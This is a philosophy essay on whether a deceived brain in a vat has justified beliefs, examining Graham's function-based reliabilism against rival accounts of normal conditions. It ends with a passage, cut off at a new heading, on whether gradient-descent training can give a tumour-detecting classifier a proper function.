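The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a design plan can be modelled as a set of triples, each giving a circumstance, a response and a purpose. This account is very close to grade two, except in where the functions come from.

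Plantinga wanted to explain what turns a true belief into knowledge, and grade two isn't enough for that. In Bertrand Russell's example, someone looks at a stopped clock at the moment it happens to show the right time, and so has a true belief about the time but doesn't know it. Plantinga later added a "resolution condition", which Graham interprets as a safety requirement. This brings Plantinga's final account to grade four. Graham doesn't say which grade knowledge requires.

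In 2004, Michael Bergmann weakened the same account by removing the requirement of a suitable environment, and called what remained justification. On his definition, a belief is justified if it comes from properly functioning faculties that aim at truth and are reliable in the environments for which they were "designed". This is the original wording of grade one. It already counts Vicki's beliefs as justified, because it doesn't require her faculties to be reliable where she forms them.

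### How normal functioning "encodes" reliability

A definition can give the right answer about a case without explaining it. Graham has this complaint about reliabilists who pick out a special set of circumstances and hold that any process that is reliable there justifies beliefs everywhere. It is unclear why a process's success in one place should help a belief that it produces somewhere else. His own explanation depends on how things get etiological functions, and it can be set out as follows:

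1. A process acquires an etiological function by producing an effect, in a certain way and in certain circumstances, often enough to help explain why the process exists or persists.
2. Normal functioning is working in that way, and normal conditions are those circumstances and relevantly similar ones.
3. So a thing with an etiological function will fulfil it often enough when it functions normally in normal conditions.
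4. Vicki's perceptual system has the etiological function of reliably forming true beliefs.
5. So her system reliably forms true beliefs when it functions normally in normal conditions, and nobody can fully understand what its normal functioning is without understanding this.
6. A standard that people must understand in terms of reaching truth and avoiding error is an epistemic standard, and meeting it is an epistemic success.
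7. The basic grade of justification consists in meeting the standard of normal functioning.
8. A process can function normally outside normal conditions.
9. Vicki's perceptual system is functioning normally in the vat, so her perceptual beliefs have grade one.

When Graham writes that normal functioning "encodes" reliably getting things right, he means step 5. He illustrates step 8 with a car in a mechanic's workshop, which can be in perfect working order even though it can't take anyone anywhere while its wheels are off the ground.

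Step 3 follows from the definitions, so Graham thinks that it is necessarily true, other things being equal, and that we can know it without observation. Whether a particular system has such a function depends on the facts of its history. The argument doesn't work for design functions, because they don't depend on past success. Someone who thinks a designer gave Vicki's faculties their functions therefore needs a different explanation of why her beliefs are justified.

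Step 4 also limits which deceived believers the argument covers. Graham means someone with an ordinary history, such as a person whom aliens have kidnapped and connected to a computer. Descartes imagined a mind with no body or physical surroundings, which would have no history of successful perception. Graham doesn't count this as a counterexample because he thinks such a mind is impossible.

### Two other explanations

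Some reliabilists, including Sosa, argue more simply that Vicki's beliefs are justified because her perceptual system would reliably form true beliefs in normal conditions. Graham thinks a simple process reliabilist can reasonably reject this argument, because it shows that her beliefs would be justified in normal conditions, not that they are justified in the vat. Similarly, a man may be poor even if he would have been rich had his parents been rich.

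Graham's argument relies on the fact that Vicki's system, while in the vat, still meets the standard set by its past success. The two explanations also differ on Swampman's first glance at the red ball, because his visual system would be reliable in ordinary conditions before it had a standard to meet.

Burge holds that a perceptual state can justify a belief only if its nature makes it a reliable route to truth. An experience of red is the kind of state it is partly because perceptual systems have interacted with red things in the past. The circumstances of those interactions are therefore relevant to whether the experience justifies beliefs, while its reliability or unreliability elsewhere is accidental.

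Graham reconstructs the rest of Burge's argument in eight steps, roughly as follows. A justified belief can be false because of abnormal surroundings, such as a distorting mirror or strange lighting. A brain in a vat is in surroundings that are abnormal in the same general way, but much more thoroughly. There is no principled difference between a few errors caused by abnormal surroundings and a great many, so a belief can be justified even in surroundings where nearly every perceptual belief is false.

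Graham agrees with the conclusion but doesn't think Burge has explained it. He imagines a "bounded" reliabilist, who accepts Burge's account of perceptual states but thinks beliefs are justified only in normal conditions. She can agree that justified beliefs are sometimes false, because perception makes mistakes in normal conditions too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear to have different lengths because of the arrowheads at their ends. Graham suggests that this happens because a normally working visual system trades some accuracy for efficiency. A bounded reliabilist can accept justified errors of this kind but deny that a belief caused by a distorting mirror is justified.

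She can also say that a reliable route to truth allows occasional error but not constant error, even if she can't say at what point errors become too frequent. Similarly, there is a difference between a bald man and a man with a full head of hair, though no exact number of hairs separates them.

Graham's remaining criticism, the most important for his own theory, is that Burge's argument, if it works, removes a reason for denying that Vicki's beliefs are justified but doesn't identify anything good about them that has survived the move to the vat. In an imaginary conversation with a defender of Burge, Graham suggests that part of a good route to truth survives. The whole route requires normal functioning in normal conditions, and Vicki still has the normal functioning. Burge told Graham in correspondence that he accepts a normal-functioning account, so the two agree more than readers would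 gather from Burge's published argument.

### Is Vicki's belief justified, or only well formed?

A bounded reliabilist could raise a similar doubt about Graham's own argument. The standard for packing a parachute well depends on what will slow a fall through air. On the Moon, which has almost no air, a well-packed parachute still meets that standard but gives no protection. The reliabilist could say that Vicki's perceptual system likewise meets a standard that people can understand only in terms of truth, but no longer gives her beliefs any justification. She disagrees with step 7, which nothing earlier in the argument establishes.

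The idea that justification is part of a good route to truth doesn't settle the matter either, because normal conditions are also part of the route. If a person with badly damaged eyesight looks around a park on a clear day, the good light doesn't justify his guesses about distant animals. Graham needs a reason for tying justification to normal functioning rather than to normal conditions. The best available reason seems to be that justification concerns how somebody formed a belief, and normal functioning is a standard for forming beliefs well. Good light helps people meet their goals, but it isn't something that they or their faculties do well or badly.

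Mona Simion's *Knowledge-First Functionalism* (2019) gives some independent support for separating justification from success. Simion argues against Timothy Williamson and others who hold that only knowledge is justified. On their view, a deceived person breaks the rule that one should believe only what one knows but isn't to blame, and people mistake this lack of blame for justification.

Simion replies that people distinguish justified actions from successful ones in other domains. In her example, she is justified in taking Euston Road to King's Cross station because this has worked hundreds of times, even if a demon has moved the station that day. The example is convincing, but it doesn't show that Vicki's beliefs are justified. A bounded reliabilist can accept that the traveller is justified, because her method nearly always works and fails only this once, whereas Vicki's method fails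 every time she uses it in the vat.

Another of Simion's arguments is more useful. In an example of Goldman's, Ben predicts the outcomes of battles by astrology because everybody in his culture does. He has no way of knowing better, so he isn't to blame for his beliefs. Yet he seems worse off than a person who uses good methods but is unlucky, since it would be right to tell Ben to change his methods and to encourage the unlucky person to continue. Simion groups massively deceived people with the unlucky ones.

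Neither Ben nor Vicki is reliable in their current circumstances, and neither is to blame. Graham can explain why Vicki still seems to be doing better. Her perceptual system works in a way that persisted because it reliably produced true beliefs, whereas Ben's astrology has no such record. So Vicki's beliefs do seem to have a positive standing that Ben's lack.

Some reliabilists would call this standing "rationality". Thomas Senor, Jack Lyons and Sanford Goldberg (who has since changed his mind) denied that Vicki's beliefs are justified, which Graham calls the "heroic" response to the demon problem. Philosophers who take this view usually allow that she is rational to hold those beliefs. But if being rational means having beliefs and experiences that fit together, Ben could be just as rational as Vicki. The difference between them must then lie in how they form their beliefs, and it is reasonable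 to call that a difference in justification. Someone who reserves the word "justification" for beliefs that are likely to be true in the believer's actual circumstances would disagree, but partly about how to use the word.

Graham can't fully accept the usual internalist claim that Vicki's beliefs are exactly as justified as Norma's. On his account the two women are equal at grade one, but Norma's perceptual beliefs also have grade two, and most of them have a higher grade still. He can say, however, that the intuition of equality concerns grade one.

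### Does justification need a history of benefit?

Simion agrees with Graham that justification depends on proper functioning, but she disagrees about which function matters. On her view, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a properly functioning process whose etiological function is to generate knowledge. She has also argued, against accounts like Graham's, that a history of biological benefit is neither necessary nor sufficient for justification. She thinks these accounts misapply the theory of functions to epistemology, and she proposes to correct the mistake while still explaining justification in terms of functions.

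A history of benefit might be unnecessary for justification. Suppose some people can reliably tell two very similar kinds of lichen apart by sight because of a quirk in how their brains process colour, and the difference between the lichens has never mattered to anyone. Their beliefs about lichen seem just as justified as their beliefs about goats.

Graham could reply that these beliefs come from vision, which has the right function, so the quirk doesn't need a function of its own. This depends on choosing vision as the relevant process, which brings back the generality problem. If the ability were completely separate from the rest of vision, he would have to deny that it justifies any beliefs until feedback gave it a function. He is willing to accept this, since he thinks a lucky accident that makes somebody reliable doesn't justify her beliefs. He says the same about the man with the temperature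 device.

A history of benefit might also be insufficient for justification. Graham's account excludes processes that helped their owners by producing comforting falsehoods, because he requires the benefit to have come from reliably forming true beliefs. A harder case is a species whose members wake every morning believing there is water to the north. Their ancestors lived south of a long river, so the belief was nearly always true and helped them survive. The process that produces this belief has the required function and is functioning normally, but the animals haven't seen, heard or remembered anything that supports the belief.

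Graham could compare this animal with the babies in Boyce and Moon's paper, who supposedly know, without having learned it, that hidden objects continue to exist. If an inherited expectation can be knowledge, it can presumably be justified too. The comparison helps, but the case is harder for him if somebody moves the animal across the river while it sleeps. When it wakes, its belief is false and it is outside normal conditions. Under Graham's clauses, the belief still gets grade one, the same as Vicki's perceptual beliefs. Yet many people would probably be less willing to call it justified, because Vicki responds appropriately to her experience while the animal isn't responding to anything. Part of the intuition about Vicki may therefore come from how she responds to her experience, which Graham's clauses don't mention. He could answer that responding to experience is simply how human perception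 normally functions, but this would not explain why the animal's belief seems less justified.

In *Knowledge Comes First*, Simion argues that knowledge is the relevant function because belief-forming systems represent the world, and a belief represents it successfully only if it is knowledge. *Knowledge-First Epistemology* (Simion 2025) treats epistemology as an independent normative domain organised around generating knowledge. If the domain is independent, a process may have an epistemic function without having helped anybody survive, which would answer the worry about lichen.

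Even with this change, Simion's function is still etiological. A process has it only if it generated knowledge in the past, so Swampman's first glance is as much a problem for her as for Graham. The two should also agree about Vicki. If her perceptual system acquired the function of generating knowledge before she entered the vat, it can function properly there without generating any.

Graham and Simion would disagree about processes that reliably produce true beliefs without producing knowledge. Suppose somebody believes, of every ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, that it will lose. He is right about 999,999 of them, but many philosophers deny that he knows of any particular ticket, before the draw, that it will lose. If this habit had persisted because the true beliefs it produced stopped people from wasting money, his beliefs would meet Graham's clauses for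 grade one. On Simion's view they would be unjustified, because people are justified in believing only what knowledge-generating systems deliver. Anyone who thinks a very high chance of truth is enough for justification has a reason to prefer Graham's account here.

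## What makes conditions normal?

Several reliabilists, including Graham, hold that Vicki is justified because her perceptual system is reliable in some favoured set of circumstances. Graham calls this the "special-circumstances" response to the demon problem. Its defenders disagree about which circumstances are special, and the choice affects who counts as justified.

Three cases bring out the differences:

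- **Vicki** led an ordinary life until somebody put her in the vat last night.
- **The otters** live in a lake that used to be clear. Distant things look fainter through water than near ones, and the otters judge distance by how faint a thing looks. Then a mine upstream clouds the lake for good. Everything looks fainter, so the otters believe that fish are further away than they are. They survive by feeling for shellfish on the lake bed.
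- **The vat community** consists of people who live in vats, as all their ancestors did. Machines feed them, breed them and give them experiences just like Norma's.

### Worlds that fit our general beliefs

In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman proposed that a belief is justified, in any possible world, if the process that formed it is reliable in normal worlds, which are worlds with the general features we believe the actual world has. We believe, for example, that there are lasting physical objects, that they cause our experiences, and that no demon interferes. Perception is reliable in such worlds, so Vicki's beliefs are justified. Wishful thinking isn't reliable in them, so it doesn't justify anything. The theory is also reassuring if we worry that a demon has always deceived all of us. Even if one had, perception would be reliable in the worlds that fit our general beliefs,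 so our beliefs would still be justified.

Goldman abandoned the theory two years later. Graham lists some of Goldman's reasons. It was unclear which of our general beliefs should define the normal worlds. Any selection might admit worlds very unlike one another, and the theory left open whether a process had to be reliable in all of them. It was also unclear who "we" are, since people's general beliefs change over time. Pollock and Cruz added that our general beliefs may themselves be unjustified, so that if most people believed in witchcraft, for example, normal worlds would contain witches.

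One of Graham's own objections is that our general beliefs probably contradict each other somewhere. No possible world fits a contradictory set of beliefs, so there may be no normal worlds, in which case no belief is justified. He also thinks a reliabilist shouldn't make justification depend on what people happen to believe, and he asks whether animals would have known nothing if humans had never existed.

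A defender of Goldman can answer both objections. She could use worlds that fit most of our general beliefs instead of all of them. As for animals, the theory uses the beliefs people actually hold to pick out a class of possible worlds, and what matters is how reliable a process is in those worlds. A wolf's eyesight is reliable in them even if the wolf's own world contains no humans. Human opinion still has a strange role in this theory, but the theory doesn't imply that wolves can know things only if humans exist.

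An example that Goldman credits to Cohen is more damaging. In an imagined world, people use clairvoyance waves, which resemble light or sound, to detect their surroundings as accurately as we do by sight. Their beliefs seem justified. But clairvoyance isn't reliable in worlds that fit our general beliefs, so on Goldman's theory their beliefs are unjustified. Goldman concluded that "it seems wise to abandon the normal-worlds version of reliabilism".

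The theory could use each community's own general beliefs instead. The aliens believe in clairvoyance waves, so their normal worlds would contain those waves. But Ben's culture believes that the outcome of battles can be read in the stars, and astrology is reliable in worlds that fit that belief. His predictions would then be justified, and the theory could no longer exclude bad methods that a whole culture accepts.

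Goldman had suggested different circumstances in 1979, namely environments that nobody has manipulated. Graham replies that people manipulate their environments constantly. Someone who turns on a lamp at night doesn't lose her justification for believing what she sees. The theory could be limited to excluding manipulation meant to deceive, but accidents can mislead people just as thoroughly, and the theory would need another reason to exclude them.

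### The actual world

At other times Goldman preferred a simpler theory, on which a belief in any possible world is justified if the process that formed it is reliable in the actual world. This theory doesn't require anyone to sort through our general beliefs. Perception is reliable in the actual world, so Vicki's beliefs are justified. But the clairvoyant aliens are a problem for this theory too, because clairvoyance isn't reliable in our world.

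Sosa avoids this problem by treating "actual" like the word "here", which refers to wherever the speaker is. When the aliens call their beliefs justified, they mean that the process is reliable in their own world, and they are right.

Graham first published his objection to this proposal in 2016. On the proposal, when we call the aliens' beliefs justified, we are talking about reliability in our world, so what we say is false, even though the aliens would be right to call the same beliefs justified. We speak truly when we call Vicki's beliefs justified, but she is wrong if she says so herself. Graham finds both results hard to accept.

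For a time Sosa could reply that there are two sorts of justification, one for beliefs whose source is reliable in the believer's world and another for beliefs whose source is reliable in ours. Juan Comesaña similarly argued in 2002 that a sentence such as "her belief is justified" can be read in two ways. The aliens' beliefs then have the first sort of justification and Vicki's have the second. Graham answers with an alien in a vat. Its clairvoyance is unreliable both in the vat and in our world, so its beliefs have neither sort, yet its situation is just like Vicki's. Graham's answer seems right, because the only difference is that Vicki's senses happen to be the kind that work in our world.

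A defender of Sosa might say that nobody talks to people in other possible worlds, so we shouldn't trust our sense of what their words would mean. This reply weakens the point about what Vicki says of herself, but it doesn't help with the alien in the vat, a case we can describe entirely in our own words.

The actual world is also an odd standard because of its size. Graham points out that normal circumstances for human perception are only a small part of a vast universe. Suppose a distant civilisation keeps trillions of brains like ours in vats. Most visual beliefs in the actual world would then be false, and by that standard nobody on Earth would seem to be justified in believing what they see.

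The meaning of "reliable" also matters. Goldman allowed that it could mean either how often a process is right in the long run or its propensity to be right. If it means long-run frequency, an otter that judged distance correctly before the mine opened could lose its justification because of mistakes its descendants made centuries later.

### The environment a designer had in mind

Plantinga's theory of warrant requires an environment like the one for which the believer's faculties were designed. Kenneth Boyce and Alvin Plantinga (2012) argue in *Proper Functionalism* that this requirement is needed because creatures with a good design plan might end up in a place where their ways of forming beliefs are wildly unreliable, and their beliefs there would lack warrant. Bergmann's theory of justification drops the requirement, so it can count Vicki's beliefs as justified.

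But a design plan doesn't cover everything that could happen. In Plantinga's *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), a radio has a circuit breaker that trips during a moderate electrical surge. The radio's design plan may not cover a lightning strike or being at the bottom of an ocean trench. If it doesn't, there is no particular way the radio is supposed to work in those circumstances. Plantinga says the same about a person who has an experience of red during a massive heart attack.

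This is a problem for Bergmann, because if the human design plan doesn't cover life in a vat, Vicki's faculties may be working neither properly nor improperly. He could reply that the plan specifies how to respond to an experience of red, whatever causes it. That seems reasonable, but he would then have to describe the plan in terms of the believer's experiences rather than her surroundings.

Plantinga's resolution condition concerns the mini-environment, the detailed circumstances in which a person forms one particular belief. The maxi-environment is the general setting of human life, with light, air, visible objects, other people and regularities in nature. Suppose Anna looks across her lawn and correctly believes that Paul is standing in his driveway. Unknown to her, Paul's identical twin Peter is visiting. Her maxi-environment is fine, but she doesn't know that the man is Paul, because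 she would have believed the same thing if she had seen Peter.

Plantinga tried to define a favourable mini-environment using probability. Let D be everything in the mini-environment that Anna's faculties can detect on this occasion, and let r be some reasonably high probability. The mini-environment is favourable if and only if it contains no undetected circumstance S such that

P(Anna's belief is true | D and S) < r.

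Peter's visit is such a circumstance. If we know only that Anna sees a man who looks like Paul and that Paul's double is nearby, the probability that she is looking at Paul may be only about one half.

Thad Botham found a counterexample. Suppose Paul has no twin, but his uncle in London has just told a friend that Paul's identical twin is visiting him. The lie is an undetected circumstance that lowers the probability of Anna's belief below r. But surely a lie told thousands of miles away doesn't stop her from knowing that she is looking at Paul.

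As a repair, Boyce and Plantinga suggest that the mini-environment is favourable if nothing undetected in it rules out something Anna takes for granted in forming her belief, such as that nobody nearby looks just like Paul. They admit they can't say exactly what it is to take something for granted, and they half expect another counterexample. Their problem concerns knowledge, but a similar one arises for justification, because the same surroundings can be normal on a general description and abnormal on a detailed one.

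### The environment that gave perception its content

According to Graham, Burge holds that normal conditions are those that explain how perceptual states came to represent what they do, and conditions similar to those.

He chooses these circumstances because he thinks perceptual states must be reliable by their nature, not by accident. If a bolt of lightning made somebody accurately clairvoyant, her new ability would be reliable only by accident and wouldn't justify her beliefs. Graham and Pedersen (2020), in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, summarise the requirement as the normal functioning of a competence that is reliable in normal conditions.

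This theory deals with the clairvoyant aliens better than Goldman's or Sosa's does. The aliens' perceptual states acquired their content through clairvoyance waves, so a world with those waves is normal for them. An alien moved to a vat is in the same position as Vicki. It also makes no difference who describes the case.

In *Entitlement*, Burge (2020) distinguishes biological functions, which contribute to survival and reproduction, from representational functions, and he doesn't base his theory on biological benefit. A false belief fails as a belief even if it is useful, so every belief has the representational function of being true. On Burge's theory, someone who can distinguish two kinds of lichen may therefore have justified beliefs about them even if the difference has never mattered to anybody.

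He once thought perception had to be reliable in the environment that gave it its content, but he now allows exceptions, such as the rabbit's perception of danger. So reliability in normal conditions is a further requirement for justification, and not every perceptual state meets it.

Nicholas Silins argues in *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement* (2012) that Burge hasn't shown why accidental reliability isn't enough. He also argues that we can explain non-accidental reliability equally well without Burge's theory of content. Graham agrees with Burge on the first point but not the second, because he thinks an etiological function can also make reliability non-accidental.

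The vat community is the hardest case for Burge. If states get their content from what they interact with, it is hard to see how people who have never had contact with red balls could have experiences of red balls. Their states may represent nothing, or they may represent whatever in the computer regularly causes them, in which case many of the community's beliefs may be true. Graham denies that a brain that had always been in a vat, with no causal or explanatory connection to a wider environment, could be deceived. If the community has had enough contact with the world to have beliefs about it, but its perception has never been reliable, those beliefs are unjustified on Burge's theory.

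### Typical conditions and conditions that need no explanation

In everyday speech, "normal" often means usual. Jarrett Leplin's *A Theory of Epistemic Justification* (2009) defends a version of reliabilism based on the conditions typical of a method's use. This standard is easy to apply because it doesn't require a designer, a theory of content or an evolutionary history. Human beings typically use their eyes outside vats, so by this standard Vicki's beliefs are justified.

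But typical conditions can be bad. Suppose sailors on a foggy coast judge distant ships correctly on the 40 clear days of the year and usually misjudge them on the other 325. Their eyesight is unreliable in the conditions typical of its use, so on this view a sailor's belief about a ship would be unjustified even when he sees it perfectly on a clear day. Leplin could say that looking through clear air is a separate method with its own typical conditions. But then we need to know how to divide up methods, which is the generality problem again.

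Martin Smith, in *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016), separates what is normal from what is common. If a wall looks red to someone but isn't, there must be some explanation, such as a coloured light or a fault in her eyes. A lottery ticket's winning needs no special explanation, because some ticket had to win. Smith holds that evidence gives a belief the support needed for justification when, given that evidence, the belief's falsehood would need more explanation than its truth. So a man who believes his ticket will lose just because the odds against it are a million to one isn't justified, although he is very probably right.

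Other philosophers use normality to analyse knowledge. According to Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow, a person can know that she isn't in a given situation if it is sufficiently less normal than her actual one. Norma can therefore know that she isn't in a vat. Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese connect knowledge with skill and assess a skill partly by whether it leads to success when conditions are normal for the task.

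Smith's proposal works well for Vicki, since it takes a vat and a supercomputer to explain why her beliefs are false. It is harder to apply to the otters. A nearby fish that looks faint needs an explanation in a clear lake, but not in the clouded lake, where everything looks faint. Similarly, false experiences are not unusual in the vat community. Anyone who uses the proposal has to decide whether the standard is what needs explaining in the believer's world or in ours. Applying our standard to everybody invites Graham's objection to Sosa.

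### The conditions behind past success

Graham defines normal conditions by how a process acquired its function, and Ruth Millikan published a similar notion in 1984. For her, normal conditions are the ones we have to mention to explain how a thing's ancestors performed their function.

Normal conditions need not be common. Animals eat most acorns, and many others fall where they can't grow. Damp soil and enough light are still normal conditions for an acorn, because they explain how earlier acorns grew into oaks. In the same way, clear days could be normal for the sailors' eyesight if their successes on those days explain why they still have it.

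Graham and Millikan, like Burge, define normal conditions by reference to the past, but their notion applies to anything with an etiological function. It therefore covers memory, reasoning and learned skills like chicken-sexing as well as perception. Graham's argument that normal functioning encodes reliability also depends on this notion.

If perceptual systems acquire their functions through past success, those of the vat community can't have acquired the function of forming true beliefs, because they have never reliably done so. None of the community's perceptual beliefs then has even grade one. Graham accepts this result, and says that if our own world turned out to be a demon world, our perceptual experiences wouldn't justify our beliefs either.

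This concession is serious because Cohen originally raised the problem about us. In a passage that Howell (2019) quotes, Cohen supposes that a demon has made our perception, memory and inference unreliable without our noticing, and thinks we would still have "every reason for holding our beliefs that we have in the actual world". Most people who find Vicki's beliefs justified would probably find ours justified in this case too. On Graham's theory, they would be justified only if we or our ancestors had once perceived the world reliably.

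Graham's defence is that nobody can consistently accept every claim that seems attractive about perception and justification. Internalists hold that perceptual experience necessarily helps to justify beliefs. Reliabilists hold that whatever justifies beliefs must be a reliable route to truth. Descartes could accept both claims because he thought God would not let certain kinds of experience mislead us. But natural selection doesn't guarantee that perception is reliable, even in the conditions that shaped it. Anyone who accepts no such guarantee must give up one of the claims, and Graham gives up the internalist one. This gives reliabilists a good reason to accept his verdict on the vat community, but internalists will see that verdict as a reason to reject reliabilism.

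### Verdicts on the three cases

| Normal conditions | Vicki | The otters | The vat community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds that fit our general beliefs | Justified | Unclear, since our general beliefs may not settle how clear lakes are | Justified |
| The speaker's actual world | Justified when we say so, but not when she does | Depends on how we measure reliability | Justified if it is in another world, but not if it is us |
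| Designer's environment, which the believer must be in | No warrant | No warrant | No warrant |
| Designer's environment, which the believer may have left | Justified | Justified | Justified only if the designer had ordinary surroundings in mind |
| Environment that gave perception its content | Justified | Justified, unless the content has changed | Not justified, if its members have such beliefs at all |
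| Typical conditions of use | Justified | Justified at first, but not once cloudy water is typical | Not justified |
| Conditions that need no special explanation | Justified | Depends on whose standard we use | Depends on whose standard we use |
| Conditions behind past success | Grade one | Grade one at first, then disputed | No grade |

These theories differ little on Vicki's case. Only Plantinga's clearly implies that she lacks the status it defines, and that status is warrant, which a false belief can never have. The theories differ much more on the otters and the vat community, so anyone choosing between them should consider those cases more closely than is usual in the debate.

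### How finely should we describe past conditions?

Nobody today lives in exactly the circumstances in which human vision acquired its function, so whether our conditions are normal depends on what counts as relevantly similar. Human eyes evolved mainly under sunlight. If normal conditions are "outdoors in daylight", then someone working under electric lights is outside them, and her beliefs about what she sees have only grade one. If normal conditions are "light entering the eyes", she is in them, but so is someone looking into a distorting mirror. If they are "something stimulating the visual system", even Vicki is in normal conditions.

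Graham could say that circumstances are relevantly similar if the process is reliable in them. This would correctly exclude the distorting mirror and the vat. But it would also make it true by definition that a process is reliable in normal conditions, whereas he wants this to follow from how the process acquired its function.

A better answer is that circumstances are relevantly similar if they share the features that explain past success. Colour vision worked partly because daylight contains a broad mix of wavelengths, so differently coloured surfaces sent different light to the eye. Ordinary white office lighting is similar enough, but an old-fashioned yellow street lamp isn't. Nearly all its light is one colour, so a red car and a blue one may both look grey under it. Whether a light is normal for colour vision therefore depends on its wavelengths, not on whether it is electric. The same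 approach explains why the clouded lake is abnormal for the otters, whose method worked because clear water made a near fish look distinct.

This doesn't settle every case, because we can give the same explanation in more or less detail. Suppose the animal that hears a predator in every rustle lives where foxes hunt mainly at dusk. Out of every 1,000 rustles, 100 occur at dusk, and a fox causes 70 of them. The other 900 occur at other times, and a fox causes only 10. The animal's belief is true for 70 per cent of the rustles at dusk, but for only 8 per cent of all rustles.

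The animal's habit persisted because of the 80 true beliefs, and 70 of those occurred at dusk. The habit is fairly reliable in normal conditions if those are "a meadow at dusk", but nearly always wrong if they are "a meadow where foxes hunt". If we chose "a rustle caused by a fox", the habit would be infallible.

Graham must reject this last description, or any process with a few lucky successes would count as reliable. He could require us to describe the conditions without mentioning anything that guarantees success. This fits his claim that sperm rarely succeed even in normal conditions, which he doesn't restrict to the cases where one reaches an egg first. But the rule doesn't settle whether the normal conditions are the meadow at dusk or the meadow at any hour.

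The choice affects even grade one, which requires a process with the function of reliably forming true beliefs. Whether the habit has this function depends on how reliable it was in the past, which in turn depends on which past occasions we count. Reliabilists already had to decide which process formed a belief, and Graham also has to decide which period to use when measuring that process's success.

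This may not matter much in some cases. Human vision, for example, has probably been reliable under most reasonable descriptions of its past. The problem is most serious for processes that worked well in some of the circumstances that shaped them and badly in others.

### Old selection and recent selection

Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any animal fly. If selection favoured a trait for one effect long ago and for another more recently, a theory of functions needs a rule for whether the old effect is still a function. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994) defines a trait's functions as the effects that explain why selection has maintained it in the recent past. A kiwi's tiny wings descend from wings used for flying, but flight hasn't helped any kiwi for a very long time, so on this theory flying is no longer their function.

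On this theory, whether an otter's belief has a grade depends on when the otter lives. When the mine first clouds the lake, judging distance by faintness has recently been useful, so it still has the function of reliably forming true beliefs, and the otters' mistaken beliefs have grade one, like Vicki's. A thousand generations later, the method hasn't helped any otter in recent times. Even if it has survived because nothing selected against it, it has lost that function, and the beliefs it produces have no grade. If selection in the distant past is enough for the method to keep its function, those beliefs still have grade one.

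Godfrey-Smith's answer seems better for the later otters. Their way of judging distance isn't suited to the only lake they have ever known, and it seems odd to justify their beliefs by appeal to water that gave their remote ancestors a clear view. But an otter in the thousandth generation responds to its experience exactly as one in the first did. Anyone who thinks Vicki's beliefs are justified because of how she responds to her experience will be reluctant to treat the two otters differently.

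It isn't obvious which answer Graham should give. On one of his definitions, a thing has a function if it exists partly because past things of its type had a certain effect. Taken literally, this lets a function last as long as ancient successes help explain why the thing exists, so a kiwi's wings might still be for flying. On the organizational theory, a trait's function depends instead on what the trait has done for the individual that has it. An otter born in the clouded lake has never benefited from judging distance by sight, so on this theory its method has no such function. Graham accepts both selection and self-maintenance as sources of functions. If either is enough, and he sets no limit on how old the selection can be, the later otters' beliefs have grade one.

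He could add a limit, but he would have to apply it carefully. Suppose Vicki spends 30 years in the vat, where her perception does nothing to keep her alive. If functions depended only on an individual's recent history, her beliefs might gradually lose their justification, even though she still formed them in the same way. Godfrey-Smith's theory avoids this result because it concerns the trait in a population. Human vision keeps its function as long as other people's eyes have recently been useful to them.

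Plantinga faces a similar question about design plans and also favours the present one. In *Warrant and Proper Function*, he imagines turning a refrigerator into a food warmer by reversing a circuit. It then works properly by its new plan and very badly by its old one. If beings from Alpha Centauri redesigned our minds for aesthetic purposes, our beliefs would lack warrant even if the old plan had aimed at truth, because warrant depends on the current plan. A designer usually changes a plan at a definite moment, but there is seldom such a moment under selection, and any exact cutoff in generations would be arbitrary. Functions, and the justification that depends on them, might instead weaken gradually.

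The same process could turn Vicki's situation into that of the vat community. Suppose everybody on Earth enters a vat tonight, and machines raise all later generations there. Tomorrow everyone's perceptual beliefs will have grade one. Their children's beliefs presumably will too, because the children will inherit visual systems that recently had the right function. If old selection is enough, the beliefs of all their descendants will also have grade one. On Godfrey-Smith's theory, later generations' beliefs will eventually lose that grade, even if each generation sees and believes just what the one before it did.

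## Can training give a model a proper function?

A short training period doesn't by itself prevent a model from having a proper function. Developers may train a model in a few days, far less time than human vision took to acquire its function, but a child can learn a skill with a function just as quickly. The three-clause definition requires only that a thing produces an effect, that the effect benefits the system containing the thing, and that the thing exists there because of that benefit. Graham applies the definition to organs, learned skills and ways of forming beliefs. Applying it to trained models goes beyond what he claims.

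Suppose developers train a classifier to find tumours in scans, using 50,000 old scans, each labelled with whether a biopsy later found a tumour. The trained classifier outputs a probability that a new scan shows a tumour, and the surrounding software flags the scan for a doctor if the probability is above a set threshold. We needn't assume that the classifier has beliefs. The closest thing it could have to the function of reliably forming true beliefs is the function of reliably giving correct answers about tumours.

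### Does gradient descent select anything?

Gradient descent trains a model in small steps that lower a penalty on its outputs. If a scan shows a tumour and the classifier gives "tumour" a probability of p, the penalty is −ln p. The classifier computes p from a raw score s as p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the slope of the penalty with respect to s is p − 1. The slope is −0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and −0.9 at 0.1, so the upward push on the score is 90 times as strong for the wrong answer as for the right one. Training therefore leaves parameters nearly unchanged when they give right answers and mainly changes those that give wrong ones.

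In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that training preserves the combinations of connection strengths that have the right effects and modifies the others, so the preserved combinations have the function of producing the effects that preserved them. He follows Nicholas Shea, who treats natural selection and learning from feedback as separate sources of functions. Shea includes learning because it too builds complex systems that bring about results robustly.

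According to Butlin, any process of this kind involves an entity with changeable features, an environment, inputs, outputs that affect the environment, and feedback that determines which features stay. The tumour classifier fits this description loosely, because its answers during training affect only the penalty and not the old scans. Butlin also accepts that the analogy with natural selection is imperfect, because selection acts on a population and learning acts on a single system.

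Another difference is that gradient descent calculates which small change to the current parameters would lower the penalty, then makes that change, rather than trying several sets of parameters and keeping the best. Each training step adopts values that nobody has tried, whereas a child learning to tie his shoes repeats a movement that has already worked. The final values therefore have no record of success until somebody tests them. This matters less than it might seem, because the steps are small and the final classifier works almost exactly as it did a few steps earlier.

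Garson's theory of functions requires a population in which some variants outlast others. The connections inside a model might be such a population. Many training programs shrink every connection slightly at each step, so a connection stays strong only if it keeps helping to lower the penalty. Useful connections then outlast useless ones, much as useful neurons outlast those the brain prunes. This would give functions to connections, though not yet to the classifier as a whole.

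### Choosing among finished models

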